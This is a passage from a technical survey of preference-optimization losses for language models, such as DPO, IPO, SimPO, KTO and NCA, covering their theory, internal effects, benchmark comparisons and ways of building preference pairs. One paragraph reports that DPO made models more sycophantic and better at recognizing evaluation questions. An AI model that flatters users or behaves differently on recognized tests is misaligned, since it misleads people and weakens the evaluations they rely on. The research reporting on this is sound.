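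Most of these results depend on GPT-4's judgements. The researchers compared its judgements of the summaries with those of human raters. GPT-4 agreed with the raters in 67% of the comparisons involving DPO, and the raters agreed with one another in 65%. DPO took some months to catch on. According to Lambert, researchers found the right data and settings only around the fall of 2023, when models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made it popular.

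### Near-deterministic preferences and IPO

The claim that DPO and RLHF share an optimum depends on three premises, all of which have drawn objections: preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data cover the relevant responses, and the policy can reach the optimum.

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF depends less on the Bradley-Terry model than the derivation suggests. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the two methods have the same optimal policy even when preferences don't follow that model, provided that some finite reward function minimizes the reward-model loss. Both methods then fit the same imperfect scores to people's choices. Their objection concerns data for which no finite reward function is the best fit.

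Suppose everyone prefers one response to another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 100% preference requires an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability at any value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty has no effect on the optimum.

This problem can arise even when preferences aren't unanimous. If people prefer a response 80% of the time, three independent labels will all favor it about half the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) likewise proves that the RLHF optimum does not always minimize the DPO loss. In the proof, widening the margin slightly from that optimum lowers the loss.

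RLHF has the same weakness in theory, since its ideal reward model would also produce infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that real reward models avoid this problem because they underfit the data, partly through deliberate regularization. Their rewards are therefore moderate, which keeps the policy near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model to provide this protection, although stopping training early helps.

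Their alternative is identity preference optimization (IPO). It defines a response's reward as the probability that people prefer it to another response drawn from the policy that generated the data. This reward can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some influence. The resulting loss is a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

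The IPO loss penalizes the policy when the gap between the two log-ratios is either above or below a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$. In the worked example above, the gap after training is 6 and the target at $\beta = 0.1$ is 5, so an IPO step would narrow the gap, whereas a DPO step would widen it.

The difference is clearest when two responses are equally likely under the reference and everyone prefers one of them. DPO's optimum gives the preferred response a probability of 100% at every $\beta$, while IPO's gives it 99% at $\beta = 0.1$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 51% at $\beta = 10$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small policies on three responses, with one label for each pair. DPO put all the probability on the preferred response at every setting they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as $\beta$ rose. However, these policies were short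 tables of probabilities, and the paper has no experiments on language models.

IPO's fixed target can be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with an IPO loss of zero can still rank a pair wrongly if the reference favored the rejected response strongly enough. In the worked example, the reference favors the rejected response by 2, so the target gap of 1 at $\beta = 0.5$ wouldn't reverse the ranking. IPO's optimum also depends on how the pairs were sampled, because IPO rewards a response for beating whatever else was sampled. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives an explicit formula for this optimum in terms of the preferences, the reference policy and the sampling method.

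Labels can also be wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) analyzes a version of DPO that corrects for labels flipped at random at a known rate $\varepsilon$. With this correction, the bound on the estimation error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.67 when one label in five is wrong.

### Responses missing from the data

The DPO loss depends only on the responses that appear in preference pairs. If a dataset compares only the first two of three possible responses, the loss might be lowest when the first is three times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 would then minimize it, but so would 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96. The data therefore don't rule out a policy that nearly always gives the third response, which nobody has judged. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use a similar example to show that IPO has infinitely many solutions when the data omit a response,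 and the same reasoning applies to DPO.

RLHF has some protection because it samples from the policy during training. If the policy starts to assign more probability to a response that no annotator judged, that response appears among the samples, and the KL penalty applies to it. The protection is incomplete because the reward model's score for that response is still extrapolated from the responses that were judged.

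For real models, pairs sampled from the SFT model may contain few of the responses that the best policy would give. *Provably Robust DPO* notes that DPO therefore need not converge to the optimal policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can fail even if we address this by requiring the reference to give every response a reasonable probability, so that no policy can raise any response's probability by more than a fixed factor.

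### Policies that cannot reach the optimum

The derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response independently of the rest. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompt and response, so a change that raises the probability of one response also affects many others. As a result, the network usually cannot represent the true reward exactly as an implicit reward, a problem statisticians call misspecification. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO settles on the implicit reward that best reproduces people's choices, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The result can therefore depend on which comparisons were collected.

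They give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference has $\theta = 0$, which makes all three equally likely, so coverage is as good as it can be. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and people usually prefer A. DPO can make A more likely than C only by raising $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of B, the best response. With $\beta = 2$, DPO arrives at $\theta = 0.5$. The probability of B drops from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88.

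Neither more comparisons in the same proportions nor a better optimizer would help. If most of the comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have lowered $\theta$ and improved the policy. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the average reward in both cases, because it weights responses by how often the policy generates them, not by how often annotators compared them.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified loss that adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty keeps the offsets close to values that would leave the RLHF optimum unchanged, so they can account for the part of the true reward that the network can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised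 this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. When they trained on some MMLU-Pro questions and tested on others, DPO scored 46.6%, IPO 47.2% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

These gains are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it, since per-response offsets might also help by absorbing noisy labels. The gains are also weak evidence for IPO. In a separate test of how well smaller models ranked pairs, IPO did better than DPO in some settings and worse in others. The theory is most accurate when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays near the reference. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ as low as 0.05.

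*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that DPO's shortfall in reward is at least proportional to the degree of misspecification, $\gamma$, while RLHF's scales with $\gamma^2$. At $\gamma = 0.08$, the shortfalls are on the order of 0.08 for DPO and 0.006 for RLHF. The result assumes a reward model with enough capacity, so it doesn't show that RLHF is always the better choice. When $\gamma$ is below about 0.02, errors from limited data or imperfect optimization may matter more.

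### What changes inside the model

Much of the work on DPO's internal effects concerns toxic language, which is easy to provoke and measure. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small model that was already old. Each of its layers contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by how active the neuron is. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognize toxic text from the internal state, then picked the 128 neurons whose vectors pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. Several of these vectors clearly promoted swear words or insults.

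Lee and colleagues created 24,576 preference pairs, each with an ordinary continuation as the chosen response and one steered toward toxicity as the rejected response. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, and the vectors that promote toxic text were still in place. Small shifts spread over many layers had moved the model's internal state away from the region that activated the toxic neurons. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and they could bring the toxic behavior back by reactivating those neurons.

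Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, revised this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), which repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three larger models. When they set only the toxic neurons in each original model to their average activity after DPO, they reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The figure was highest for GPT-2, which may be why the earlier explanation had looked adequate.

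The rest of the effect was spread across the network. In each model, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO and the remainder contributed more, so the improvement was the net result of many opposing changes. Yang and colleagues then copied over the new activity of only the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO, including many that counteract toxic language. Toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and almost as far in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A large reduction is less surprising because the test left out the changes that increased toxicity. The test also somewhat worsened a measure of general language quality.

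A simpler geometric description applies to a single choice of token. A model's score for a token is the dot product of its final internal state $h$ and a vector $e$ belonging to that token. When two tokens compete after the same text, the softmax denominator cancels, much as $Z(x)$ does in the derivation of DPO:

$$\log \pi(y^+\mid x) - \log \pi(y^-\mid x) = h \cdot (e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$$

*MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO as approximately adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state. To favor "Paris" over "Lyon", training moves the state along the "Paris" vector minus the "Lyon" vector. For longer responses, this formula is exact only at the first token where the two responses differ, because after that token the model is continuing from different texts.

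General preference data have less uniform effects. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six training methods to three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, then tested how well a linear probe could tell chosen from rejected responses using the models' internal states. The probe did worse after DPO in Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, but generally better after GRPO and KTO. Yet DPO barely changed these two models' scores on the conversational benchmark MT-Bench (from 6.33 to 6.45 for Llama 3.2 and from 7.35 to 7.39 for Qwen3). DPO can therefore change how a model represents preferences without much visible effect on its answers. Results also differed between model families, so findings from one model may not apply to another.

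*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to predict what DPO will teach a model by examining the preference data before training. The method compares how strongly features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognizable concepts, appear in chosen and rejected responses. On the Dolci preference dataset, these comparisons explained about 90% of the variation in how the features changed after DPO. A version that looked at particular kinds of prompts was less accurate, but it identified specific behaviors that DPO made more common: sycophancy about physics, adding links to answers on sensitive topics, and recognizing questions from well-known evaluation datasets.

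## Other contrastive losses and what each one changes

The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Most other contrastive losses keep this structure and change one part of it, such as the function applied to the margin, the treatment of doubtful labels, the way each response is scored, or the number of responses compared.

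### The penalty and the margin

SLiC-HF appeared shortly before DPO, in May 2023. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied a hinge loss directly to the policy's log-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

The last term is an SFT loss on a target response $y^*$, which keeps the model near its starting point without a reference policy. The hinge term pushes the two responses apart with constant force until the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by $\delta$. Zhao and colleagues used $\delta = 1$, so the push stops once the chosen response is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. DPO's push weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

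Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and a separate ranking model compared its summaries with human-written ones. The SFT model won 45% of the time. Further SFT on the chosen responses raised this to 52%, while SLiC-HF on the full pairs raised it to 83%, so the rejected responses evidently supplied useful information. The average summary also grew from 24 words to 41. Another version, trained on ranked samples from the SFT model, beat an earlier 6-billion-parameter PPO model in 66% of human comparisons, but its summaries were slightly longer, and correcting for length removed most of the advantage.

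SLiC-HF uses the same $\delta$ for every pair, whether the chosen response is slightly better or far better. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, made the required margin depend on the difference in quality:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{offset}} = -\log\sigma(m - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\log\big(s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $s$ is a quality score from a person or a classifier. With $\alpha = 1$, a score difference of 2 gives an offset of 0.69, a difference of 1 gives zero, and a difference of 0.5 gives −0.69. At a margin of 0.6, DPO gives every pair a gradient weight of 0.35. The offset raises the weight to 0.52 for a score difference of 2 and lowers it to 0.22 for a difference of 0.5.

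Offset DPO's advantage over DPO was clearest when data were scarce. With 8,000 or 9,000 preference pairs, DPO barely reduced the toxicity of a 2.7-billion-parameter model's text, while offset DPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods were closer. On summarization, offset DPO beat DPO in 48% to 62% of direct comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. Each of these figures comes from only 100 prompts, so most are compatible with no difference between the methods.

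### Doubtful labels

Preference labels are often wrong or ambiguous. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the noise rate at 20% to 40%, for both human and AI annotators. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed in 2023, assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are the wrong way round:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

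Conservative DPO's gradient weight is DPO's weight minus $\varepsilon$. It reaches zero at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.2 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and above that the gradient pushes the margin back down. Conservative DPO therefore keeps the margin from growing without limit, as it can under DPO when every label for a pair agrees.

It does not recover the true preferences, however. Suppose people prefer one response 80% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1.39, but one label in ten is flipped. The recorded labels then favor that response only 74% of the time. DPO would settle at a margin of 1.05, and conservative DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would settle at 0.81, even further from the truth. *Provably Robust DPO* corrects this bias by subtracting the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it:

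$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In the example, this loss is lowest at the correct margin of 1.39. But if a pair has only one label, as most do, the robust loss falls without limit as the margin grows, and its gradient weight never drops below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The correction works on average over many labels, while conservative DPO gives more protection against overfitting a single label. Both methods use the same $\varepsilon$ for every pair, whereas *RE-PO* estimates how likely each label is to be correct.

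### The reference policy and length

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a slight increase in each token's probability can give a long response a high score. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) averages over tokens instead and drops the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

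Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a fixed target margin. The two scores can rank the same responses differently:

| Response | Tokens | Policy log-probability | Reference log-probability | Summed log-ratio | Policy average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 | −120 | −130 | 10 | −1.2 |
| Short | 10 | −8 | −12 | 4 | −0.8 |

The long response scores higher on DPO's summed log-ratio, although its tokens gained only 0.1 on average, compared with 0.4 for the short response. The short response scores higher on SimPO's per-token average. If annotators had chosen the short response, the pair would be ordered wrongly under DPO and correctly under SimPO.

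Dropping the reference model saves computation and removes a weakness of DPO, whose margin can be positive even when the policy favors the rejected response. In SimPO, a positive difference in scores means that the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability per token. However, the loss does not depend on the starting policy, so only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the policy moves from it. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, point out that SimPO can be treated as having a uniform reference policy, which gives every token the same probability and therefore cancels when one per-token average is subtracted from the other.

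### Single responses and the missing partner

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button produces labels for single responses, with no second response to subtract. KTO and binary classifier optimization (BCO) compare each response's implicit reward with a shared baseline $b$. Leaving out optional weights that balance good and bad examples, their losses are:

| | Response labeled good | Response labeled bad | Baseline $b$ |
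|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | $1-\sigma(\hat r_\theta - b)$ | $1-\sigma(b - \hat r_\theta)$ | $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference |
| BCO | $-\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta - b)$ | $-\log\sigma(b - \hat r_\theta)$ | Midpoint of the average implicit rewards of good and bad responses |

KTO's baseline is the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the policy. Generating these responses during training would be slow, so KTO estimates the average by pairing each prompt in a batch with a response written for a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative result with zero. BCO's baseline is a running average of the implicit rewards already computed. Both methods treat the baseline as a constant when computing the gradient.

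BCO's midpoint baseline has a mathematical justification. When a good and a bad response answer the same prompt, the sum of their BCO losses is always greater than the DPO loss on that pair, so lowering the BCO loss lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. This bound is tightest when the baseline is halfway between the two responses' implicit rewards.

BCO and KTO treat surprising labels differently. Suppose a response is labeled good but its implicit reward is 5 below the baseline. BCO gives it a gradient weight of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, while KTO gives it 0.007, against a maximum of 0.25. KTO nearly ignores the example, which helps if the label is wrong but wastes a difficult example if the label is right.

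Neither baseline depends on the individual prompt. If training has lowered the implicit rewards of all responses to medical questions, even a good medical answer may fall below $b$, and the loss then raises its implicit reward regardless of how it compares with other answers to the same question. In DPO, a shift shared by both responses to a prompt cancels out. Single-response labels can still supplement pairs. According to Lambert, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combined DPO and BCO in one offline stage.

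### More than two responses

Developers often sample several responses to a prompt and score them all with a reward model. Reducing them to the best and worst discards the rest. InfoNCA keeps all $K$ responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log q_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the reward score of response $i$, $p_i$ its target probability, $\hat r_i$ its implicit reward and $\tau$ the temperature. The NCA loss uses the same targets:

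$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[p_i\log\sigma(\hat r_i) + \tfrac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\Big]$$

Both losses depend on the size of the reward scores, which may be poorly calibrated. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, use the scores only to divide the responses into an accepted set $Y^+$, with above-average scores, and a rejected set. Their loss raises the accepted set's share of the total:

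$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = -\log\frac{\sum_{i\in Y^+} e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\hat r_j}}$$

With one accepted and one rejected response, this loss is the same as DPO's. With more responses in each set, it doesn't determine how probability is divided among the accepted ones. Training pushes each accepted response up in proportion to its current $e^{\hat r_i}$, so the one with the highest $\hat r_i$ gains most, even if another has a higher reward score. A weighted version adds a term to each $\hat r_i$ that grows as the response's reward score gets further from the average, which gives outliers more influence. For a single pair, both scores are equally far from the average, so the added terms cancel and the loss doesn't depend on the strength of the preference, as it does in offset DPO.

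### Where the gradients vanish

A stationary point is a setting at which the gradient is zero, so training makes no further changes. The table below shows where each loss has one, assuming that every response's score can vary freely and, for losses on pairs, that all the labels for a pair agree.

| Loss | Stationary point |
|---|---|
| SLiC-HF, hinge term only | Any log-probability gap above $\delta$ |
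| DPO, offset DPO, SimPO | None at a finite margin |
| Conservative DPO | Margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ |
| IPO | Log-ratio gap of $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ |
| KTO, BCO | None at a finite distance from the baseline |
| InfoNCA | Gaps of $(s_i - s_j)/\tau$ between implicit rewards |
| NCA | Each implicit reward equal to $\log(K p_i)$ |
| Multi-preference optimization | None while rejected responses have any share |

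For two responses with reward scores of 2 and 1 and a temperature of 1, NCA is stationary only when the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. InfoNCA is stationary at those values too, but also at −2 and −3, where both responses are less likely than under the reference model. NCA can therefore prevent likelihood displacement, at least when the network can reach the stationary point.

As the temperature approaches zero, NCA keeps a finite target for the better response, an implicit reward of $\log 2$, but pushes the worse response's implicit reward down without limit. In the same limit, InfoNCA, like DPO, has no finite stationary point for either response.

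### Controlled comparisons

Papers that introduce a loss usually report that it beats DPO. Gupta and colleagues, for example, report an improvement of up to about 17.5% over the best earlier method on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to general instructions. Lambert thinks the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. Two recent studies held the model and the data fixed to test the effect of the loss.

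Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses on preference pairs. Four (DPO, IPO, SimPO and the preference term of ORPO) are pairwise, meaning that they depend on the difference between two scores. The other four (NCA, APO-Zero, Cal-DPO and the preference term of ASFT) are pointwise, with separate terms for the chosen and the rejected response. For general instructions, the researchers first trained each model with SFT on UltraChat, then with one of the losses on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They searched over $\beta$ and, in most cases, the learning rate for each loss, and ran similar experiments on mathematics. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, both as percentages.

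| Loss | Type | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
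| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Every loss improved greatly on SFT alone. Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss with Llama 8B on Arena-Hard, the 14B model on mathematics, and Mistral 7B on general instructions. The two groups overlapped with Qwen 7B on mathematics, and showed no clear separation with a 3B Llama model. The pairwise losses differed from one another on Arena-Hard by about the margin of error. NCA's control over the chosen response's probability brought no advantage on these benchmarks.

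Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to shift the scores of all responses to a prompt together, which doesn't change their order. Such shifts don't affect a pairwise loss. If this is right, one might also expect worse results from KTO and BCO, but the study did not include them.

Tuning had a larger effect than the choice of loss. Adding an adjustable $\beta$ to ASFT raised its win rate on Reddit summaries by 43 percentage points. After tuning, all eight losses scored between 87% and 93% on that task. The best $\beta$ for Llama 8B was 0.003 for DPO, 0.0003 for NCA and 1.0 for SimPO, so comparing every method at the same value would be unfair.

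Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested DPO and 19 alternatives on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with five runs of each. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO averaged 49.8%. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the alternatives was significantly better and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. Li concludes that changing the loss makes a difference of about one percentage point, compared with about 50 for changing the model size.

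The study can't rule out moderate gains, because even an improvement of 4.1 points failed the corrected test. A bug in the data shuffling also gave 12 of the 20 methods identical final losses in all five runs, which makes the reported variation between runs hard to interpret.

SimPO's poor result is probably due more to its settings than to the loss. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a ratio $\gamma/\beta$ of 5, whereas SimPO's creators recommend a ratio of 0.5. To meet Li's target margin, the chosen response's tokens would have to be about 150 times as probable, on average, as the rejected response's. With the same settings on a 7-billion-parameter model, though, SimPO scored 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9% and KTO at 80.2%, partly because its answers followed the required format more reliably.

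These studies support Lambert's view of the base model. In Li's experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 76% before any of this training, while the best method brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model to only 58%. The studies don't test his view of the data, because neither compared preference datasets for the same task.

They also give little information about losses that use more than binary pairs. Offset DPO uses the strength of a preference, and multi-preference optimization uses extra responses. Either could outperform DPO because of this additional information. Gorbatovski and colleagues deliberately excluded such data, and Li tested neither method.

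The loss may also matter more when the preference data are biased. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to match a reward model's scores instead of the binary labels. This method performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data, but significantly better on biased data.

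## How pairs of better and worse responses are made

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with some reason to believe that one is better. That reason can come from a judge who reads both responses or from the way the developer produced them. In both cases, training reinforces whatever consistently distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, including differences unrelated to quality.

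### Judging finished responses

The original method is to have people compare responses, and InstructGPT's labelers are the standard example. Human comparisons can teach a model preferences that nobody has managed to write down as rules, but collecting them is slow and expensive. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced the human labelers with GPT-4 in *UltraFeedback*.

UltraFeedback has 63,967 prompts. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, responded to each prompt. The pool ranged from Pythia-12B to GPT-4 and included several sizes of the same model families, so that one style of writing would appear at several levels of quality. Otherwise, a model trained on the data might learn to prefer a style instead of a better answer. GPT-4 read the four responses together, scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and explained its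 scores in writing. This produced about 340,000 pairs.

To check GPT-4's judgments, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed. On average, GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another (55% to 58%). GPT-4 was less reliable on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code, where an expert's check of the answers agreed more with the students than with GPT-4.

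The choice of judge seems to matter little among capable models. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared five judges on the same 10,000 prompts and responses. After DPO, the average benchmark score was 57.3 with GPT-4o's labels and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B's, the lowest of the five. The report also found that performance improved with more unique prompts, but expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining responses to the same prompts did not improve average performance.

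### Pairs from stronger and weaker models

A developer can avoid judging each pair of responses by taking the chosen response from a model known to be better than the one that wrote the rejected response. Xu and colleagues did this in 2023 with three OpenAI models. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 beat InstructGPT 95% of the time and ChatGPT 84% of the time, and ChatGPT beat InstructGPT 89% of the time. The researchers assumed the same order held for each prompt in their training data. They estimated that having GPT-4 label a dataset of 5 million examples would have cost $150,000.

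They trained LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instructions and compared the results with a LLaMA-7B trained by SFT on GPT-4's responses. The table gives win rates (%) against that baseline, as judged by GPT-4. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval | WizardLM test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | SLiC, GPT-4 over ChatGPT | 30.4 | 38.0 |
| Pretrained | DPO, GPT-4 over ChatGPT | 41.6 | 39.8 |
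| Pretrained | DPO, GPT-4 over InstructGPT | 45.2 | 43.1 |
| SFT on ChatGPT | SFT on GPT-4, 1 epoch | 53.2 | 47.2 |
| SFT on ChatGPT | DPO, GPT-4 over InstructGPT, 1 epoch | 58.7 | 51.9 |
| SFT on ChatGPT | SFT on GPT-4, 3 epochs | 62.1 | 48.1 |
| Previous row's model | DPO, GPT-4 over InstructGPT, 1 epoch | 66.5 | 62.5 |

DPO worked best when the better and worse responses came from the two models furthest apart in ability, probably because those pairs were mislabeled least often. SLiC did worst on those pairs, scoring 13.8% on AlpacaEval. Xu and colleagues suspect that its fixed margin is the cause.

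The last two rows support their claim that DPO still helps once SFT has stopped helping, but they did not report a fourth epoch of SFT for comparison. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model already trained on GPT-4's outputs, provides better evidence. More SFT left its win rate against ChatGPT at about 50%, while DPO raised it to 55%. In a direct comparison, the DPO version beat the SFT version 55.8% of the time.

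One curriculum began with easy pairs, which treated a GPT-4 response as better than an InstructGPT one, and gradually replaced them with harder pairs, which put ChatGPT in GPT-4's place. Compared with training on easy pairs alone, this raised the win rate from 58.7% to 59.8% on AlpacaEval and from 51.9% to 57.4% on the WizardLM test. The reverse order gave 56.8% and 47.4%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and the WizardLM test only 218, so the gains over easy pairs alone could be chance. The evidence that order matters is somewhat stronger, since easy-to-hard beat hard-to-easy on both tests, by 3 and 10 points.

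The same experiments exposed a weakness of pairing responses from two different models. When Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on their pairs and ran PPO against it, the policy collapsed and won no comparisons. The reward model scored a garbled recipe 34.6 and a coherent one 22.2. They think the reward model had learned superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT. DPO did not collapse on the same pairs, but its loss does not distinguish a better answer from one that only sounds like GPT-4.

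### Opposite prompts, revisions and constitutions

Using one model to write both responses avoids the differences that come from having two authors. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gave a model two versions of each prompt, for example one asking for a harmless response and one asking for a harmful response. The output from the first prompt became the chosen response and the output from the second became the rejected response, with no judge. The two prompts should be as similar as possible apart from the quality of interest, often differing by only a word or two, so that the outputs don't also differ in length or format.

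The alternative was to sample two responses to the same prompt and have the model judge which was better. The two responses are often nearly equal in quality, which makes the label close to random. In one example, both responses helped a user defame someone, yet the model clearly favored one.

Yang and colleagues used their pairs to train a reward model for PPO, though a contrastive loss could use them too. Human raters compared the resulting models on a scale where 4.5 means no preference. When LLaMA-7B produced the pairs, the model trained on pairs from opposite prompts scored 5.88 for helpfulness against the one trained on judged pairs. With LLaMA-30B this advantage disappeared (4.51), probably because the larger model was better at judging similar responses. At the smaller size, opposite prompts also beat SFT on the chosen responses alone, scoring 5.73 for helpfulness, but the two were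 level on harmlessness.

Tülu 3's developers varied the prompt in another way to teach precise instruction-following. They had GPT-4o relax one constraint in a prompt that had several, then used a response to the relaxed prompt as the rejected response to the original. Training on nearly 20,000 such pairs improved scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit constraints. The rejected response can be well written and still violate the original constraint, so the model mainly learns to attend to that constraint.

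CLAIR, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced in 2024, edits the response instead of the prompt. A stronger model makes minimal improvements to a response from the model being trained. The revision becomes the chosen response, and the original becomes the rejected one. The two share most of their text, so the contrast between them is mostly limited to the stronger model's edits. In the DPO gradient, the terms for tokens before the first change are identical and cancel. After that change, many of the same words appear in both responses but follow slightly different text, so training pushes their probability up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one.

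Open Character Training (2025) is a method for giving an assistant a particular character, which developers describe in a constitution. A teacher model answers with the constitution in its prompt, and its answer becomes the chosen response. The model being trained answers without the constitution, and its answer becomes the rejected response. Training on these pairs with DPO moves the model from its default behavior toward the described character, so that it no longer needs the constitution in its prompt. If the teacher is also more capable, the two responses differ in capability as well as character, and the model may learn from both differences.

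### The model's own responses or a wide gap

Researchers disagree about which property of a pair matters most. Some emphasize on-policy data, because if a policy almost never generates the rejected response, making that response even less likely changes little about the policy's output. Lambert similarly argues that on-policy responses help the loss act on the right tokens.

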